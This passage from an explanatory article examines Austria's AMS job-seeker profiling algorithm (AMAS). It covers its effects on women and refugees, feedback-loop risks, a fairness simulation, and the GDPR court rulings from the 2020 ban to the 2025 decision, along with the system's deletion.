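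These safeguards were uneven. The reserved money was for older people, disabled people and the long-term unemployed. For women, the target until then had been half of the AMS's funding budget. Women made up 42% of the registered unemployed in late 2018, so an equal split meant spending about 38% more on each woman than on each man. Hartinger-Klein told parliament in her reply that she would continue to work towards the 50% target. By April 2019, the AMS was telling the Ombud that women would still get more than their proportional share but not necessarily half, because the minister had changed her requirements. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports that Lopez pointed out that the AMS had first cited this kind of rule as protection against the algorithm.

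Refugees had the least protection. The minister's targets did not list them as a group for special support, and responsibility for their language courses was passing to the provinces. The AMS planned to place them in jobs quickly, including unskilled ones. There was more reason to expect harm to refugees than to women, although the public argument was mostly about women. Refugees were at high risk of being put in group C and had no budget reserved for them.

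The ITA researchers feared that such harm would grow. If people in group C got less effective help, fewer of them would find work. The AMS would add these results to its data, and the next version of the model would give similar people even lower scores. This could happen only if the help they lost would have worked. The AMS believed that expensive programmes did little for group C, in which case withholding them would hardly affect later scores. If the AMS was wrong, it could not learn this from a model fitted to past outcomes, which would show only that people in group C rarely found work.

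Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, simulated a loop of this kind. The AMS system inspired their work, but they used invented data and did not model the system itself. Each simulated person has two skills, one of which is lower on average in a disadvantaged group. Employers see both skills, while the employment agency sees only the skill that does not differ between the groups, though it can also consider which group a person belongs to.

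At each step, some people find jobs, and the agency sorts the rest by predicted time out of work. Those with good prospects get brief help and return to the market at once. In the basic version, those with poor prospects stay out of the market for five steps, and their skills improve for longer. The agency keeps updating its predictions using the record of who found work and when.

When the agency used group membership, the skill gap between the groups shrank in every scenario, though it never closed. It shrank least when only people with good prospects received help. When the agency ignored group membership, the gap mostly stayed the same. But using group membership also harmed some individuals. With unbiased employers, 10–20% of the people labelled as having poor prospects had good ones and would have got the better label had they belonged to the other group. With biased employers, this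 share roughly doubled.

So a loop need not make inequality worse, and removing sex from a model does not necessarily help women. But the result depends heavily on what the simulated agency does for people with low scores. Scher and colleagues assume that the agency's help raises people's skills and that there are enough jobs for everyone with the right skills. Their simulation also has only two levels of prospects, so it has no middle group like the one on which the AMS meant to spend most of its money.

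## Was the system lawful?

The last court to rule, the Federal Administrative Court, found the system lawful under data protection law. In September 2025 it annulled the Data Protection Authority's ban for the second time, after a higher court had set aside its first annulment. The judges relied on the rules the AMS had written for its counsellors, because the system had never gone into compulsory use. No court decided whether the system discriminated or whether it was a good way to distribute help.

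Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the case depended on whether Austrian law gave the AMS enough authority to compute the scores and whether the scores amounted to automated decisions. Article 22 GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

| Date | Body | Sufficient legal basis? | Automated decision under Article 22? | Result |
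|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data Protection Authority | No | Yes | Ban from 1 January 2021 |
| 18 December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Yes | No | Ban annulled |
| 21 December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Yes | Possibly, but facts missing | Annulment set aside |
| 1 September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Yes | No | Ban annulled again |

### The ban

The Data Protection Authority opened the case on its own initiative in March 2020. PPC Land reports that the AMS sent it detailed documentation on 11 August. The authority issued its ban within days. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) dates the ban to 16 August, while VOL.AT's news agency report *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* gives 19 August. The ban was to apply from 1 January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then, which a new law could have provided.

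The regulator objected mainly to that legal basis. Austria's Data Protection Act allows public authorities to interfere with people's data only under a sufficiently precise law. The AMS had cited provisions that set out its goals and how it should pursue them, but the regulator found these too general. It classified the scoring as profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. In its view, the score had an "informational added value" beyond the records used to calculate it, and the law would have had to mention this explicitly.

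The regulator also found a breach of Article 22. It acknowledged that the AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to the counsellor. But it considered the guidelines neither binding on the AMS nor open to outside review, and it could not rule out that a counsellor would sometimes rely on the score alone. It later argued in court that shorter counselling sessions would encourage such reliance. The ITA researchers also worried that counsellors would routinely accept the score.

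### The first annulment

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban two weeks before it was due to take effect. As the legal basis, it cited the Employment Service Act, which lists the data the AMS may process and limits their use to its tasks. The regulator had not disputed that a counsellor could judge a job seeker's chances from the same data. The court saw no added value in using a computer for this, since a human assessor also has to weigh one characteristic against another.

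That argument does not account for the outcomes of past job seekers, which the score drew on and which a counsellor could not see in the client's own file. The "added value" the regulator cited was therefore real, though this does not settle whether the law had to mention it expressly.

The court read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. It held that the guidelines did bind all AMS offices. They required counsellors to discuss the score with the client, record any disagreement and then decide. The ITA researchers' main objection was that counsellors would routinely accept the scores. The court did not test this objection because it considered routine acceptance a question of how well the AMS enforced its own rules, which lay outside the case.

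The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Automated Decisionmaking* that the AMS could use the system nationwide from the spring. The AMS later said it had already deleted the system. The Federal Administrative Court allowed an appeal because Austria's highest courts had not yet ruled on profiling under the GDPR, and the regulator appealed.

### A sufficient legal basis

Three years later, the Supreme Administrative Court agreed that the legal basis was sufficient, but for different reasons. It concluded that the AMS advises job seekers in a private-law capacity, so the strict rule for authorities on which the regulator had based its main objection did not apply. The AMS does act as a public authority when it decides on unemployment benefit, but counselling is also open to people who draw no benefit. Nobody has a legal claim to a particular support plan, and the plan cannot directly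 trigger a benefit sanction.

Because job seekers had no legal claim, they already could not enforce a different decision about their support. Under this reasoning, the lack of a claim also helped to exempt the AMS from the stricter data protection rule.

The court held that, under the GDPR, a law need only describe the public task clearly, not each way of processing data for it. The Employment Service Act met this standard because it set out the AMS's tasks and listed the data. Job seekers could therefore foresee that the AMS would use their data to assess their position on the labour market.

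Health data have stronger protection and may be processed on this ground only for a "substantial" public interest. The court found that getting people into work and using public money efficiently met this standard. It added that the AMS processed information only about health problems that limited the work a person could do, and that the law prohibited the AMS from disclosing health data to employers. The regulator had insisted that profiling needed a more specific law than other processing. The court answered that Article 22 of the GDPR deals with the particular dangers of profiling, and the annulment failed because of that article.

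### When a score counts as a decision

The Supreme Administrative Court had waited for a ruling by the EU Court of Justice, which came on 7 December 2023. The ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that computes the probability that a person will repay a debt and passes this score to banks. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused a loan to a consumer whose score was too low. The EU court had to decide whether SCHUFA made an automated decision when it computed the score, or whether only the bank made a decision.

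The EU court set out three conditions for Article 22. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly serious effects. The court held that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which met the second condition. The third was met because the bank drew heavily on the score, so a low one seriously affected the applicant. Computing the score was therefore itself an automated decision.

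The court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could treat its score as preparation and would not have to explain it under the rules for automated decisions. The bank would have to explain its refusal but would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant might not be able to find out from either of them.

This part of the reasoning fits the AMS less well because the AMS both computed the score and used it, so a job seeker could have asked it about both steps. The Supreme Administrative Court applied the test without discussing this difference. It held that computing the IC score could itself be a prohibited decision if the score largely determined a person's group and thereby seriously affected them.

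The counsellor's final say did not settle whether the system was lawful, since the bank in the credit-scoring case also had the final say on the loan. Training and guidelines might show that the score was not the only factor in grouping job-seekers, but it could still be the decisive one. The Federal Administrative Court had checked only whether a person was involved and had not established how much that involvement affected the result.

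The lower court now had to find out how counsellors were supposed to use the score, what other factors they had to consider and how much weight those factors would have. It also had to hold a hearing where both sides could comment and add facts. The higher court did not declare the system unlawful.

But the court saw little legal basis for the system if the score did turn out to be decisive. Article 22 allows automated decisions where a contract requires them, where the person explicitly consents, or where a law permits them and includes suitable safeguards. Contracts and consent were not at issue, and the court found no provision in the Employment Service Act that met the third exception, though it left open whether a suitable rule existed elsewhere.

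If the AMS algorithm made automated decisions, job seekers were entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind them. A law that permits such decisions must also let people give their point of view, contest the result and have a person intervene. The AMS's complaint procedure did not offer all of these safeguards.

### The ruling of 2025

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court found that the score would not be decisive. According to PPC Land, the court held that counsellors played a substantive role. They were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score where their own assessment differed, and they always had to interview the job seeker before making that assessment.

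The court based its conclusion on several safeguards. The AMS trained counsellors to look for things the model left out, and the software could not overwrite a counsellor's correction. Counsellors could read an explanation of the classification. Each regional office had an "AMAS representative" who could check a score that looked wrong and an ombudsperson who handled complaints. Managers could see how often counsellors changed scores and step in if a counsellor routinely accepted them.

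In NEGZ's *Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus* (2025), slides on the use of AI in public administration, the lawyer David Wagner writes that counsellors also had to take clients' concerns and fears seriously.

These findings cover rules, training and software functions, but not what counsellors did with scores over months of ordinary work. The published accounts of the ruling give no figure for how often counsellors changed a score. The nearest number is the one-in-four disagreement in the AMS's pilot, but it compares two assessments and does not show how often a counsellor would overrule the computer in a short session.

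The evidence in the SCHUFA case was stronger, because the referring court knew how banks behaved when a score was too low. The Austrian court had to predict how counsellors would behave, and it found "no indications" that they would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. That finding means little, because the system had hardly been used. The GDPR also requires the organisation that processes the data to be able to show that it follows the rules, as the EU court repeated in its SCHUFA ruling.

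The regulator was also making a prediction, and cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation without using their own discretion. The ITA researchers had evidence from daily use in Poland, but the safeguards there were weaker.

Monitoring was the AMS's best answer to that worry, because it meant the AMS was treating routine acceptance as a real risk. But it would have been hard to do well. Counsellors in the pilot mostly agreed with the forecasts anyway, so a high acceptance rate would not prove that they were deferring to the computer. To test for that, the AMS would have had to record some counsellors' judgements before they saw the score and compare these with their decisions afterwards.

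The safeguards also look weaker in the AMS's training slides of March 2020 than in the ruling. The explanatory texts were missing for many clients and unreliable for the rest, though the AMS may have improved them before it sent its documentation to the regulator in August. The performance targets ignored counsellors' corrections and so conflicted with the duty to deviate.

In another case that month, decided on 25 September 2025, the regulator ruled against the credit agency KSV1870, whose automated score alone had led an energy supplier to reject a customer, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The AMS's plans, by contrast, required a counsellor to speak to the person first.

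The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal against its AMAS ruling. The regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde, could still try an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in the EU agency's database on platform work. It is unclear whether the regulator did so. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), does not list the case among the year's notable court rulings.

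### What the courts did not decide

All three rulings were about whether the regulator could ban the system on the grounds it had given. Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD), in *Privacy in Bavaria* (2025), summarises the last ruling as dealing with how Article 22 relates to the GDPR's general conditions for lawful processing and how it applies to a model of job chances. Equal treatment law was not part of the case. A woman who believed that the deduction for her sex had kept her off a course would have needed a different legal claim, and no court has ruled on one.

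Article 22 could have brought discrimination into the case. In SCHUFA, the EU court said that a law permitting automated decisions must require suitable statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discriminatory effects. If the Austrian court had found the score decisive, it would have had to look for a law with these safeguards. Because it found that Article 22 did not apply, it did not need to examine whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others.

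The courts also did not weigh the system's benefits against its intrusion into people's privacy in any detail. The Supreme Administrative Court remarked that nobody had disputed that the processing was proportionate to its purpose, and it saw no reason to doubt this. The regulator had not used data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs, as a ground for its ban. The courts therefore did not have to consider whether the model was accurate enough to be worth using, or whether spending most on the middle group was sensible policy.

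### Deletion and aftermath

The AMS won too late to use the system. After the ruling, Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that the ban had also covered data storage, so the AMS had to delete all its work on AMAS in autumn 2020. He said the project was worth around €2.5 million and almost all of that was lost, VOL.AT reports. The figure is plausible because the contract with Synthesis and six years of the AMS's other yearly project costs add up to roughly €2.4 million.

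It is less clear why the AMS had to delete so much so early. The ban did not take effect until January 2021, and the AMS was challenging it in court. The Supreme Administrative Court quotes the ban as covering processing data to determine job seekers' chances. Storing personal data counts as processing, but a model's coefficients and technical documentation are not obviously personal data. Kopf's reported statement does not explain why the AMS had to delete these too.

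Kopf's account of the system's deletion conflicts with some reports of the ruling, which suggest that the system survived. PPC Land writes that the AMS continued a voluntary pilot until the courts had clarified the law, and Eurofound writes that the ruling supports the tool's "continued use". Kopf's account is better evidence because it comes from the system's owner.

Kopf said the ruling certified that the AMS had acted lawfully. He complained that people had publicly prejudged the case, some of them despite knowing better, and said this damaged debate, showed hostility to technology and undermined trust in institutions. He has a point about those who had treated a breach of data protection law as established. But the ITA researchers' criticisms of the hit rate, the choice of variables and the plans for group C were not before the court, so the ruling did not settle them. Neither the researchers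 nor the regulator appears to have responded to him publicly.

The AMS does not intend to rebuild AMAS. Kopf said that too much time had passed and that one would probably now use AI instead of the old regression calculations. The AMS is exchanging ideas with employment services in other European countries and continuing its own research, but Kopf did not announce a successor system.
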